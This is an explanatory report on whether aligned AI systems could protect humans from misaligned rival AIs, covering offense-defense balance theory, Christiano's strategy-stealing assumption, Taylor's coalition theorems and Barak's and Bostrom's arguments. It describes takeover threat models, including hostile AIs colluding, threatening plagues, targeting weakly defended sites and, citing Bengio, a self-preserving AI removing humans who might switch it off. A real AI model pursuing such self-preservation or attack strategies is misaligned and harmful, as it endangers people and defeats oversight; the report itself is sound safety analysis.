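# Could aligned AI systems protect humans from misaligned rivals? The balance between attack and defence

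## What is being asked, and what has to be kept alive?

This report is about a future in which several powerful AI systems exist at the same time. Some of them work to keep humans alive. Others pursue goals that do not include human survival, or that humans obstruct. People still depend on food grown in soil, treated water, hospitals and power stations. Could the systems on the human side, which may well be the weaker side, protect people for as long as they need these things?

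An *aligned* AI tries to do what the humans it serves want, which here includes keeping them alive. A *misaligned* AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. It need not be hostile, since human survival may be irrelevant to its goals. A *multipolar* world has several powerful AI systems, or groups of them, none of which can dictate to the rest. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch contrasts this with a "unipolar" world, which has a single superpower.

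Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that smarter, good AIs will take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people. But Yoshua Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody can be sure a majority of good AIs would defeat a rogue minority.

No AI systems have yet fought each other over human survival, so claims about such a contest rest mostly on models and judgement, with some measurements from related fields such as disease control and computer security.

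### Attack and defence as a ratio

The vocabulary of attack and defence comes from the study of war. *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), defines offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis wanted to explain why states that would all prefer peace still arm against each other. He argued that what makes one state safer tends to make its neighbours less safe, and that this problem eases when defence has the advantage and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Geography and technology influence both conditions.

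"Easier" is hard to measure, so later scholars replaced it with cost. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a state must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1, which favours defence.

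Neither definition fits a computer virus or a pandemic, where nobody is trying to take territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) offer a definition that does in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They use a function F(A, D) to give the degree of success, S, that an attacker can expect from investing A when the defender invests D. Two measures of the balance follow from this function.

- Fix a level of success and find the smallest A that achieves it against a given D. The balance is D divided by that A. In the example above it is one third. A value over one means that the attack costs less than the defence it overcomes, so a higher number here is bad news for the defender, the reverse of the older convention.
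- Fix the ratio of the two investments and ask how much success the attacker can expect.

By "offense-defense balance", writers on AI usually mean the cost comparison, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attack relative to what the attacker spends on it. But aligned systems may be a minority, and in that case the fixed-ratio measure is closer to the real worry. It measures how much harm gets through when the aligned systems have a given fraction of their rivals' resources, such as a quarter.

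Garfinkel and Dafoe's version also drops two assumptions in the $3 million example. The first is that an attack either succeeds or fails, whereas an attack on a power grid may black out a district for a day or a country for a month. The second is that the ratio stays the same as spending grows, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million.

### Why there is no single balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of *an* offense-defense balance, because each one holds only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Whether AI "favours offense" can therefore differ from case to case.

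The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, uses invented countries to show how the balance between attack and defence can change with the attacker's aim and target, even when its army stays the same. If Countryland wants half the territory of its mountainous neighbour Nationplace, attacking takes three times the resources of defending, a ratio of 3:1. If Countryland wants all of the territory, Nationplace's small population has to spread out to defend it, and the ratio falls to 1:1. If Countryland instead attacks Stateground, which has a long exposed coast, the ratio is 1:2.

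The amount that each side spends also matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that half a border wall is worth much less than half as much as a whole one, because attackers can walk round the end. In 1940 Germany went round the Maginot Line, the fortifications France had built along part of its eastern border but had not extended along Belgium, apparently partly because of cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much. That is a judgement about history, but it fits their simple mathematical models of ground invasions and attacks on software, in which growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

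Any two rivals also have two balances between attack and defence, one for each direction of attack. Suppose that Countryland must spend six times as much as Nationplace to defend itself, and three times as much to attack. Countryland is at a disadvantage either way, but the disadvantage is smaller when it attacks, so it has a reason to strike first. The same could hold between AI systems. Aligned systems that are good at shielding cities may be hopeless at shutting down a rival, or the reverse, so we can't infer one balance from the other.

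Any average is therefore misleading. An attacker with several weapons will look for the one with the best ratio, and a defender who has made nine kinds of attack difficult may still lose to the tenth. This is one source of the defender's dilemma, the idea that a defender must succeed everywhere and every time while an attacker need succeed only once.

A defence can make a different attack more attractive. At the end of The Course Correct's example, Countryland builds impenetrable walls against both neighbours. One of them, Stateground, has long had contagious biological weapons but never dared to use them for fear that the disease would come back across the border, and the walls remove that fear.

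### Bodies, infrastructure and the living world

Stateground held back because its own citizens could fall ill, but a misaligned AI has no citizens and so lacks that reason for restraint. Much of the difficulty of protecting people from such systems comes from differences like this. People need three things that machines need far less or only in part.

The most basic thing to keep alive is the human body, which needs air, water and food at short intervals and must stay free of lethal infection and poison. Bengio argues that biological weapons have been rare in human wars because attackers are also human and cannot be sure of escaping their own weapon, since even a side with a cure faces a pathogen that mutates after release. An AI intent on eliminating humanity would not have this worry, because software does not catch diseases. The biological difference is hardly open to dispute, but the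 claim about what restrains human armies is Bengio's judgement.

Infrastructure is a less clear case, because machines depend on much of it. Data centres need electricity, cooling, communications, chips and spare parts, but they have no use for sewage works, hospitals, fertiliser plants or refrigerated trucks. If the public grid failed, an AI system that drew on it would suffer, but one with its own generators would lose little. Shared infrastructure therefore restrains an attacker up to a point. It also restrains the defender, since cutting the power line to a hostile data centre would cut off any hospital on the same line. In a scenario that Critch describes, people want to stop a network of automated companies but cannot, partly because its facilities have become so "intertwined with our basic needs".

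Humans also depend on the biosphere for food, fresh water, breathable air and temperatures that people and crops can stand. Machines need raw materials, energy and a way to get rid of heat, but not harvests or oxygen. Critch lists arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen as resources that are critical to humans but not to machines.

The list comes from the same scenario, which Critch calls the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, then engineering, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated firms begin to trade mostly with each other, in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until they can run without any outside input. For some time people get plenty of cheap goods and have no legal case to bring. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working towards something incompatible with human life, the facilities are everywhere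 and well defended, and the land, water and air are slowly depleted. Critch presents this as a story and gives no probability for it, and it should carry no more weight than that. It still widens the problem, because nobody in it launches an attack. A defender watching for one would see nothing until late, and protecting the biosphere may mean restraining an industry as well as repelling an enemy.

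### Winning, keeping power and surviving

Discussions of "good AI against bad AI" often fail to distinguish three outcomes. The first is that the aligned side wins the conflict, leaving its rivals disabled or under control. The second is that it keeps some share of power, with enough computing hardware, industry and territory to influence the future. The third is that people survive.

None of these guarantees the others. Aligned systems could defeat every rival after an engineered disease had already killed most of the people they were meant to protect. They could also keep control of half the world's factories on a planet where nothing grows. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that humans with aligned AI can copy any strategy by which an unaligned AI could gain long-run influence. This assumption is about keeping power, and it could be true even if a great many people died.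 People might also survive the aligned side's defeat if the winners had no reason to kill them and left them enough to live on, though it's unclear whether that would count as protection.

The same confusion can affect how people use evidence. A long-run graph of death rates in conflict shows no clear trend, and some writers have taken this as a sign that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. An easy conquest may kill far fewer people than a war that neither side can win.

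In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the balance depends on what S stands for. They suggest that success in an invasion could be measured by the territory captured, its economic value, or a simple yes or no. Here, S has to measure harm to people, including how many die and whether the survivors can carry on. The balance may be quite different when S measures data centres captured than when it measures deaths.

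*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicidal" for events that kill all or almost all humans. There is little reason to separate the two in a public warning, but the difference matters a great deal to a defender. With about eight billion people alive, a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of them would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because some 80 million people would survive, more than the population of France.

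Mass death and extinction also call for different defences. To prevent mass death, the defender has to protect nearly everyone, in every city, because a single gap can lead to millions of deaths. To prevent extinction, it may be enough that some groups survive somewhere with the means to feed themselves and raise children. The attacker would then have to succeed everywhere, including on remote islands and in submarines. Extinction should therefore be harder to cause than mass death, but how much harder depends on whether the survivors would still have soil, seeds, clean water and time to recover. An attacker that had ruined the biosphere might not need to find the survivors to kill them.

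### The years of dependence

At present, AI systems depend on people to mine ore, build chips and repair power lines, so a misaligned system that killed everyone would soon stop running. Bengio points out that this protection ends once robots can do the physical work AI systems need. In theory, a system that aims to preserve itself would then have a clear incentive to remove the humans who might switch it off.

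Humans, too, might eventually stop depending on their surroundings. People might live in sealed shelters with their own air, water and food, or move to places that an attacker could not easily reach. More speculatively, people might be backed up, so that they could survive the loss of their bodies. Any of these would change the defender's task. Guarding a few hundred well-built refuges is a smaller task than guarding eight billion people in the open, along with the farms that feed them and the atmosphere they breathe.

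The dangerous period starts when machines can manage without people and lasts until people no longer depend on the world as it is. Its length is unknown, but it might be very short if AI speeds up the building of refuges as much as it speeds up robotics. A defence only has to last through this period, so one that would fail after thirty years is good enough if people need it for ten.

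## How large a share of AI power would the aligned side need?

How much power the aligned systems have compared with their rivals partly determines whether a defence lasts through the years of dependence. Power here means any resource an AI system can use, such as computing hardware, money, factories, robots or land.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that people with aligned AI could expect to keep roughly the share of power they start with. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that humanity can survive even a superintelligent enemy if the aligned side is much stronger. Both arguments are more reassuring if aligned systems hold most of the power, but those systems might hold only a tenth of it.

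### Copying the rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. He asks whether humans can then expect at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources to go to things they like, or whether the AI might turn its 1 per cent into much more.

He begins his answer by imagining humanity divided into 99 groups that each control 1 per cent, the same share as the AI. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, each group can copy whatever the AI does and gain about as much long-run influence from it. By symmetry, each of the hundred players can expect a hundredth of the influence, so the 99 human groups can expect 99 per cent between them.

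The influence that people gain has to be "flexible", meaning they can decide later how to use it. Christiano includes this condition because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants paperclips can start making them at once.

"Stealing" is a term from game theory. In a reply to a reader, Christiano explains that the aligned AI doesn't need to watch its rival, because it can find good plans by the same procedure the rival uses. If the rival gets rich by trading, the aligned AI can trade the same way and put the money in a different bank account. The same seems true of most ways of gathering resources. Christiano admits there is no clean argument for the assumption, but he finds it plausible enough to treat as a default while looking for ways it could fail.

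### What the mathematics gives a minority

The symmetry step comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which proves two theorems about how much a coalition can be sure of getting. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a prize among the players in nonnegative shares that add up to one. The division may also depend on a fact about the world that the players don't know. The game is symmetric if the rules treat all players alike, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

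Suppose 90 of the 100 players in a game form one coalition and the other 10 form another. Taylor proves that if the 90 know the strategy of the other ten, they can get at least nine tenths of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. They split into nine teams of ten, and each team independently uses that strategy. The rules are the same for all ten teams, so each can expect a tenth of the prize. More generally, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure (k − 1)/k of the prize, for any whole number k above 1.

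If the ten outsiders are the aligned AI systems, this theorem shows that 90 hostile systems can limit the aligned side to a tenth. It does not show that the aligned side can get a tenth, and Taylor's other theorem shows that in some games it can't.

Her proof uses a game in which every player picks one of k options, and those who picked the most popular option split the prize equally. The 90 jointly choose an option at random and all pick it. Each outsider has a 1 in k chance of picking the same one. With 1,000 options, the ten outsiders can expect about 0.01 per cent of the prize between them, though they make up a tenth of the players. The game is artificial, but something similar could happen wherever a majority sets the terms on which everyone else trades, connects or buys electricity.

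The aligned side does better if its opponents act separately. If the other 90 systems form nine rival teams of ten, all ten teams are in the same position, and the aligned team can expect a one-tenth share. A minority can therefore expect a proportional share only if the hostile systems don't collude.

Christiano recognises this limit. One way to gain influence is to work mainly with people who share your values, which helps less if few people share them. He notes that a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the reverse. He adds that in practice a large coalition of humans could simply stop a misbehaving minority instead of copying it. But if the aligned systems are the minority, their rivals could stop them in the same way.

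The theorem guarantees even an aligned majority less than it may seem to. According to a comment under Taylor's post, there are games in which a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players can't get more than half of the prize. An aligned side with 65 per cent of the power could therefore be sure of only half of the prize. Taylor points to a more practical difficulty: the best way for a system to gather resources depends on where it is and what it already has. A strategy that works for a system with its own mines in Australia may be no use to one that rents servers in Frankfurt. To copy the strategy, the second system would have to extract the general method behind it, and Taylor says it isn't obvious how to do that.

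### The exceptions that matter here

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be able to build smart AI but not aligned AI. If some AI systems are aligned, people have at least partly overcome this problem, although the aligned systems might still be less capable than the misaligned ones.

Human fragility is the most relevant exception here. Aligned systems will want to keep humans alive, partly because humans prefer it and partly because the systems may need people to tell them what to do. An AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't need to keep humans alive, so it could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or wreck ecosystems that people rely on. Christiano adds that the machines' own need for infrastructure might offset some of this advantage, or even outweigh it.

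People also spend resources on many things besides influence over the distant future. In Christiano's example, unaligned AI has 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining influence, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs that way, so the AI could end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. An aligned minority would fare much worse by the same calculation. If aligned systems hold 10 per cent of resources and have to use nine tenths of that to feed and house people, while hostile systems spend their whole 90 per cent on gaining influence, the aligned side ends up with about 1 per cent of the influence.

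An AI system that doesn't care whether the world survives has a further advantage, because it can use productive but dangerous methods that careful systems must avoid. Christiano doesn't think this matters much, since he expects it to be much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. But some systems may try to kill everyone, and when a reader raised the case of AIs built to do so, he agreed that those who want a barren universe have an advantage.

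Unaligned systems may also cooperate more easily than humans. If their goals are simple enough to write down, they can agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together. Humans who don't yet know what they want can't do that, and need institutions to divide whatever they gain together. Christiano thinks lotteries, voting and agreed divisions of the proceeds would solve most of this problem.

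He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. This is a judgement about long-run influence, and one of his own examples shows how different keeping influence can be from protecting people. He thinks that in an extreme case humans could be put in storage and revived later, though most people would hate it and it will almost certainly not be necessary. Storage would preserve human influence nearly as well as letting people go on living normally.

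### Why a share of the future is not enough

If the universe holds as many resources as Christiano supposes, a tenth of them could support far more people than have ever lived. But that share is worth little to people who die before humanity gets it. Staying alive takes a minimum amount of resources such as water, and a person who gets only a tenth of that minimum dies.

People need a minimum of resources to survive, and this threshold can work for or against the aligned side. A tenth of the world's resources may be enough to feed eight billion people if no one attacks them, and anything above the minimum improves their lives but isn't needed for survival. If supplies fall below the minimum, people die, and the aligned side can't reverse those deaths by gaining influence later. It therefore needs an uninterrupted supply of a few essentials for as long as people depend on them, rather than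 a fair share of everything.

Taylor's theorems also concern average results, which can hide the difference between safety and disaster. An aligned side that has a one-in-ten chance of winning everything, and otherwise loses everything, gets the same share on average as one that is certain to keep a tenth. But in the first case people probably die nine times out of ten, while in the second they may all live.

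Even humans with 99 per cent of the world's resources might suffer an attack that kills most of them, if the remaining 1 per cent is enough to carry it out. The share the aligned side needs therefore depends on how much harm a rival can do with the power it has.

### Barak's argument from relative power

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Barak says at the start that he is putting his points in their strongest form, without hedges.

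Barak's main example is Kim Jong Un, who he says is probably one of the most misaligned individuals who ever lived. North Korea is estimated to have more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and it probably has biological and chemical weapons too. Two hundred years ago, a country with its technology and army might have ruled the world. Today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in income per person. Barak concludes that the danger from an unaligned agent depends on its strength relative to those around it, not its absolute strength. A lone superintelligence that wanted to wipe people out would succeed. If many actors have superintelligence, the outcome depends on the balance between aligned and unaligned systems.

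To make this more concrete, he measures intelligence in units of computing power, or compute, and divides its uses into three.

- Attackers use compute to cause harm.
- Defenders use it for policing, safety and protection.
- Everyone else uses it for neutral purposes, mostly to make money.

Barak argues that the present world order lasts because spending on defence, policing and welfare dominates spending by criminals, terrorists and rogue states. Intelligence will make both sides more effective, though perhaps not equally, so the safe ratio between them could change. But he doesn't believe that it will multiply the attacker's power without limit, and he expects the same equilibrium to hold as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'. He also proposes that developers always devote a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to safety research and monitoring.

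Barak also argues that very large attacks take disproportionately more effort than small ones. It is much harder, he says, to kill a thousand people in a single terrorist attack than to kill the same number in many small ones. He therefore expects a graph of damage against effort to be S-shaped. Damage is low at first, rises steeply and then flattens, because the last survivors are the hardest to reach. A change in the balance between attack and defence stretches or squeezes the curve along the effort axis. If the change halves the effort needed for every level of damage, killing everyone still takes far more effort than killing many people.

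More intelligent attackers might even decide against some attacks. Barak suggests that Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel might never have happened if the attackers had better predicted the results, which mostly did not advance their aims.

The general point about relative power is hard to dispute, but his examples support it unevenly. North Korea is poor and isolated, yet countries with vastly larger economies have not managed to take away its nuclear weapons, and they might not be able to stop one fired at a city. They can threaten to destroy the regime in return, which works on a ruler who wants to stay alive and in power. An AI system that has copies in many places, or that does not mind being destroyed, may not respond to the same threat. The example shows that stronger neighbours can keep a hostile power from growing, but it is much weaker evidence that they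 can keep it from killing people.

The evidence for the S-shaped curve is thin as well. Terrorists rarely kill thousands at once, perhaps because it is difficult, as Barak thinks, or perhaps because a smaller attack already gets them the attention they want. The curve is most convincing near the top, but much of humanity lies on the steep part, so billions of people could be easy to kill even if Barak is right that extinction is extremely hard to bring about.

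### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Barak presents his argument as a rejection of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means roughly today's world, with too little policing to prevent every dangerous act, too little global government to solve the worst problems between states, and people with such varied motives that somebody will want to carry out almost any given act.

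Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are technologies that do a great deal of good, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball, because humanity was lucky that they were hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and an electric current. Governments could hardly have banned all three, and nobody could have made people permanently forget the recipe.

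*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* reports that Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people), or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

This threshold is far below extinction, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Even if killing everyone is very hard, as the S-shaped curve suggests, Bostrom's hypothesis could still be true if killing a billion people became easy. Barak therefore needs a separate argument against it. He believes that as long as aligned superintelligent systems dominate unaligned ones, they will discover any dangerous technology first and leave time to prepare. His example is SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that could make nuclear weapons cheaper.

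He also thinks that Bostrom's paper underrates governments. The paper appeared in 2019, and within a year or so governments had confined whole populations to their homes to slow COVID-19. This shows that states can impose drastic measures quickly. But the lockdowns came after the virus had spread, whereas a technology that can kill a billion people before anyone reacts has to be policed in advance. Aeon's essay describes the policing or global governance needed as extraordinary and unprecedented.

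If aligned AI systems watched every laboratory and data centre and stepped in before anyone could use a black ball, Bostrom might say that the world had left the semi-anarchic condition, and his hypothesis would allow it to survive. The remaining disagreement is about whether dominant aligned systems could protect people without that much control. This question hardly applies to an aligned minority, which couldn't police stronger rivals and would have no assurance of discovering anything first.

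### Every dangerous technology is another way to lose

A reader on the forum LessWrong, where Barak also posted the essay, replied that superintelligent systems might fit about a hundred years of technological progress into five, and that many of the new technologies would be lethal. Failing to defend against even one of them may be enough to lose. To be confident of survival, one would therefore have to believe that a defence against each is possible and that the aligned systems will have it ready in time.

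Suppose, for illustration, that the defenders have a 95 per cent chance of coping with each dangerous technology, and that these chances are independent. Their chance of surviving ten such technologies would be about 60 per cent, and their chance of surviving twenty would be about 36 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all twenty, they would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of coping with each one.

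These numbers may overstate the danger because they treat each technology as an independent risk. A defender who copes with one engineered weapon probably has strengths that help against the next, such as better sensors, faster factories or a lead in research. If the same strengths decided every case, twenty technologies would be hardly more dangerous than one. The objection is therefore convincing that more technologies add danger, but much less convincing about how much they add.

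Barak answered that the reader who criticised him seemed to assume an infinite advantage for attack. The reader denied this and gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Deflecting it would have taken a finite effort, but far more than humanity could have managed in a few years.

Barak argued that the world should be able to keep unaligned superintelligent systems at bay if aligned ones completely dominate them, though he did not rule out that unaligned superintelligence could destroy the world. He had in mind dominance like that of the United States over North Korea, rather than its position relative to Russia in nuclear weapons. *Success without dignity*, a hopeful account of how AI development might go, similarly supposes that aligning roughly human-level systems may be easy and require few resources, so that aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Neither argument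 covers, or was meant to cover, an aligned side with a tenth of the power.

### What a minority would need

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what would have to be true for a minority to succeed.

Suppose that it takes r units of defence to stop one unit of attack. This is the cost comparison between attack and defence, so r is above one when attacking is cheaper. Call the aligned side's share of all AI power s. If every other system is hostile, the attackers have 1 − s, and the defence holds only if

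s / (1 − s) > r.

If r is 3, the aligned side needs more than 75 per cent of AI power, because 75 is three times 25. With a 10 per cent share, it needs r to be below 1/9, so each unit of defence must stop more than nine units of attack. Some defences may be that good, such as a vaccine that costs a few dollars and can stop a virus that took years to design. But r would have to stay below 1/9 for every attack the rivals might choose.

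The aligned side can manage with a smaller share if most AI systems are neutral. Suppose that the aligned side has 10 per cent, only 5 per cent attack, and the other 85 per cent run businesses or do other work unrelated to the conflict. The aligned minority then outweighs the attackers by 2 to 1, and its defence holds as long as r is below 2. The table compares the two cases.

| Units of defence needed per unit of attack (r) | Aligned share needed if all other AI systems attack | Aligned share needed if 5% attack |
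|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | 15% |
| 9 | 90% | 45% |
| 20 | 95% | impossible |

The shares are break-even points, so the aligned side needs slightly more. The last entry is impossible because stopping attackers with 5 per cent of all AI power at a ratio of 20 would take 100 per cent, and only 95 per cent is left. Even a defence that included every other system would then fail, and the only solution would be to have fewer attackers.

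These figures assume that each side commits all its power. If the aligned systems in the example spend half of theirs on ordinary work such as running hospitals and farms, they lose their 2 to 1 advantage and only match the attackers. Neutral systems can make a larger difference. With the aligned systems fully committed, the ratio would rise to 4 to 1 if neutral systems with another 10 per cent of the power joined the defence, and fall to 2 to 3 if they joined the attackers.

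Some neutral systems may have good reason to help, since a business loses its market if its customers die. But this reason weakens as machines come to trade mostly with each other, and a neutral system might also sell equipment to both sides. Neutral systems can also do harm themselves. The automated companies in Critch's Production Web never attack anyone, but they still use up the land, water and air that people need.

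Nobody has measured r for a conflict between advanced AI systems, and it will vary with the kind of attack. The guesses in the discussion of Barak's essay are not encouraging for an aligned side with only a minority of AI power. One reader thought that r might be well over 100 during some period of technological development for an attack meant to kill 90 per cent of people. Barak's example of a defence with a good chance of success set 5,000 biology experts against 50 attackers, which is also a ratio of 100 to 1, although he did not say that a smaller ratio would fail. If r were 100, an aligned side with 10 per cent of all AI power could hold out only against attackers with less than 0.1 per cent.

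## Why might guarding everything cost more than attacking one thing?

Defence could cost 100 times as much as attack because a defender who doesn't know where an attack will come has to protect every likely target, while the attacker pays for only one attack. The IRA announced that "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always" after it bombed Margaret Thatcher's hotel in Brighton in October 1984.

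This is the defender's dilemma, a familiar complaint in computer security. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists it among the structural advantages that attackers have historically had in cyberspace, and warns that new AI capabilities may add to them. But the dilemma assumes that one success is enough for the attacker and that protecting one place does little to protect the next. Where either assumption fails, defence can take far fewer resources.

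### How many losses does it take to lose?

A public good benefits a whole community, whoever provides it. Economists usually assume that the amount of the good is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. If each family on a low island builds the sea wall along its own land, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough.

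Human survival can follow either rule. Preventing mass death is close to a weakest-link problem, while preventing extinction is closer to best-shot.

How the harm depends on the number of sites lost can matter more than the cost of guarding or attacking each one. Suppose there are 10,000 sites, and each costs $1 million to guard and $10 million to attack. If losing any site is a disaster for everyone, the defender has to spend $10 billion to stop a $10 million attack, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If each lost site only adds its own share of the damage, an attacker who wants to destroy them all must spend $100 billion, ten times the cost of guarding them. If people survive as long as one site does, a defender with a perfect guard needs to spend only $1 million. Most real systems are somewhere in between. A country can lose a few power stations without collapsing, but not half of them.

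Hirshleifer argued that people have good reason to contribute voluntarily under the weakest-link rule, because a family that neglects its stretch of the wall floods itself as well as its neighbours, and nobody else can make up for the neglect. Under the best-shot rule, everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to succeed. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported the prediction that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

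If several aligned AI systems each guarded part of the world, they might therefore have good reason to do their share. But Hirshleifer's theory is about voluntary contributions and doesn't include an attacker who looks for the lowest stretch of wall. Also, if a willing family is too poor to build its stretch, the whole island floods unless richer neighbours build it for them.

### An attacker who chooses the target

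The political scientist Robert Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, starts with independent sites, where money spent on one does nothing for the others. The attacker is strategic and takes the defences into account when it picks a target. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studies a defender who has to distribute its resources before the attacker decides where to strike, as governments generally must with terrorism.

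In an invented example, an attack on an undefended place always succeeds and kills everyone there, and each $1 million spent defending a place lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The defender has $8 million to protect a city of a million people, a city of 500,000 and a town of 100,000.

If the defender splits the money equally, an attack on the larger city has a 73 per cent chance of success, so the attacker chooses that city and can expect to kill about 730,000 people. A better plan is to spend $6 million on the larger city and $2 million on the smaller one. The attacker can then expect to kill 400,000 people in either city. The defender spends nothing on the town, because even an attack that was sure to succeed there would kill only 100,000.

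Powell also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as border defence, intelligence or operations against the attackers. Suppose $4 million of the budget buys intelligence work that stops half of all attacks before they reach any target. If the defender spends the other $4 million on the larger city, the expected deaths fall to 300,000. The advantage of this kind of spending grows with the number of sites, because the defender doesn't have to buy it again for each one.

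In another version of the model, part of the threat is not strategic. Powell's example is public health, where the same defences may face both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. Natural outbreaks aren't aimed at the least protected city. A government would also want hospitals and disease surveillance even if nobody ever attacked, so some of the apparent cost of defence is money worth spending anyway.

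Powell's last case, in which the defender is unsure which targets the attacker prefers, is probably the closest to a conflict with misaligned AI. A government can study what terrorist groups have said and done, but aligned systems might have very little information about a hostile system's goals, including whether it aims to attack one city or all of them at once.

Experience with terrorism supports the assumption that attackers switch targets. As governments made official and military buildings harder to attack, terrorists turned more often to businesses and private individuals. This evidence comes from human groups with limited people and money, but an AI system that could compare thousands of targets at once would presumably switch more easily.

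### The single domain theorem

Attackers can also switch between kinds of attack, or domains, such as hacking, manipulation and engineered disease. If attackers can win in just one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. Some writers on AI safety call this the "single domain theorem".

It is a theorem only in name, since its conclusion follows from what "enough" means. But it is a useful warning about the "Swiss cheese" model of defence, in which several imperfect layers cover each other's holes. Layers help only if the attacker has to get through all of them. For example, even excellent computer security does not help someone who has already breathed in an engineered virus.

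It is hard to say which domains would each be enough for an attacker to kill most people, which is the relevant test here, rather than to take over. Hacking might not be enough if engineers could restore water and power by hand. Engineered disease might be, but a single domain can contain many layers of defence, because the attacker has to design the pathogen, obtain materials, produce it, release it and spread it faster than defenders can respond. Anyone who relies on the theorem therefore has to name a domain and explain why every layer in it would fail.

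### What a shared defence saves

The ratio of 1,000 to 1 came from guarding each of 10,000 sites separately. Suppose instead that the defender develops one defence for all of them, at a fixed cost of $500 million, and then pays $10,000 to install it at each site. The total is $600 million, or 60 times the cost of the same $10 million attack.

| Number of sites | Cost of guarding each separately | Cost of a shared defence |
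|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 million | $501 million |
| 10,000 | $10 billion | $600 million |
| 100,000 | $100 billion | $1.5 billion |

The shared defence costs more than it saves for a hundred sites, breaks even at about 505, and is far cheaper for the number of sites a country needs to protect. AI systems may be especially good at reducing the fixed cost, because much of it is research.

Few defences are fully shared, however. A software patch, a correction to a flawed program, comes close because it costs almost nothing to copy, but each organisation still has to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government finding that only 32 per cent of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. It argues that many firms invest little in security because they don't expect to be attacked, an expectation that cheap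 AI-driven attacks could make wrong. Hirshleifer's encouraging result fails in this weakest-link problem because a firm that neglects its security may bear only a small part of the damage.

A vaccine design can be shared in the same way, but somebody has to manufacture, transport and inject each dose. Other defences are almost entirely local. Engineers can copy the plans for an air filter or a backup generator for free, but every building needs its own. Cheap design helps much less where most of the cost is steel, labour and transport, at least until machines can do most of the work.

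If defence costs 60 times as much as attack, an aligned side facing every other AI system would still need more than 98 per cent of all AI power, by the break-even formula s / (1 − s) > r. The position is less hopeless than this suggests because a good defence can last. Apart from maintenance, the defender pays the $600 million once, but the attacker pays $10 million for every attempt. After sixty failed attacks, both sides would have spent the same amount.

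### Surviving a hundred attacks

That calculation assumes that the defence never fails. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks, its chance of stopping 100 independent attacks in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 100, it must stop about 99.95 per cent of attacks, letting through only about one in 2,000 instead of one in 100.

If the attacker needs only one success, the defence required depends on how many times the attacker can try while people still depend on their surroundings. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, slowing the attacker from 100 attempts to ten raises the chance of survival from 37 per cent to 90 per cent, without any improvement in the defence itself.

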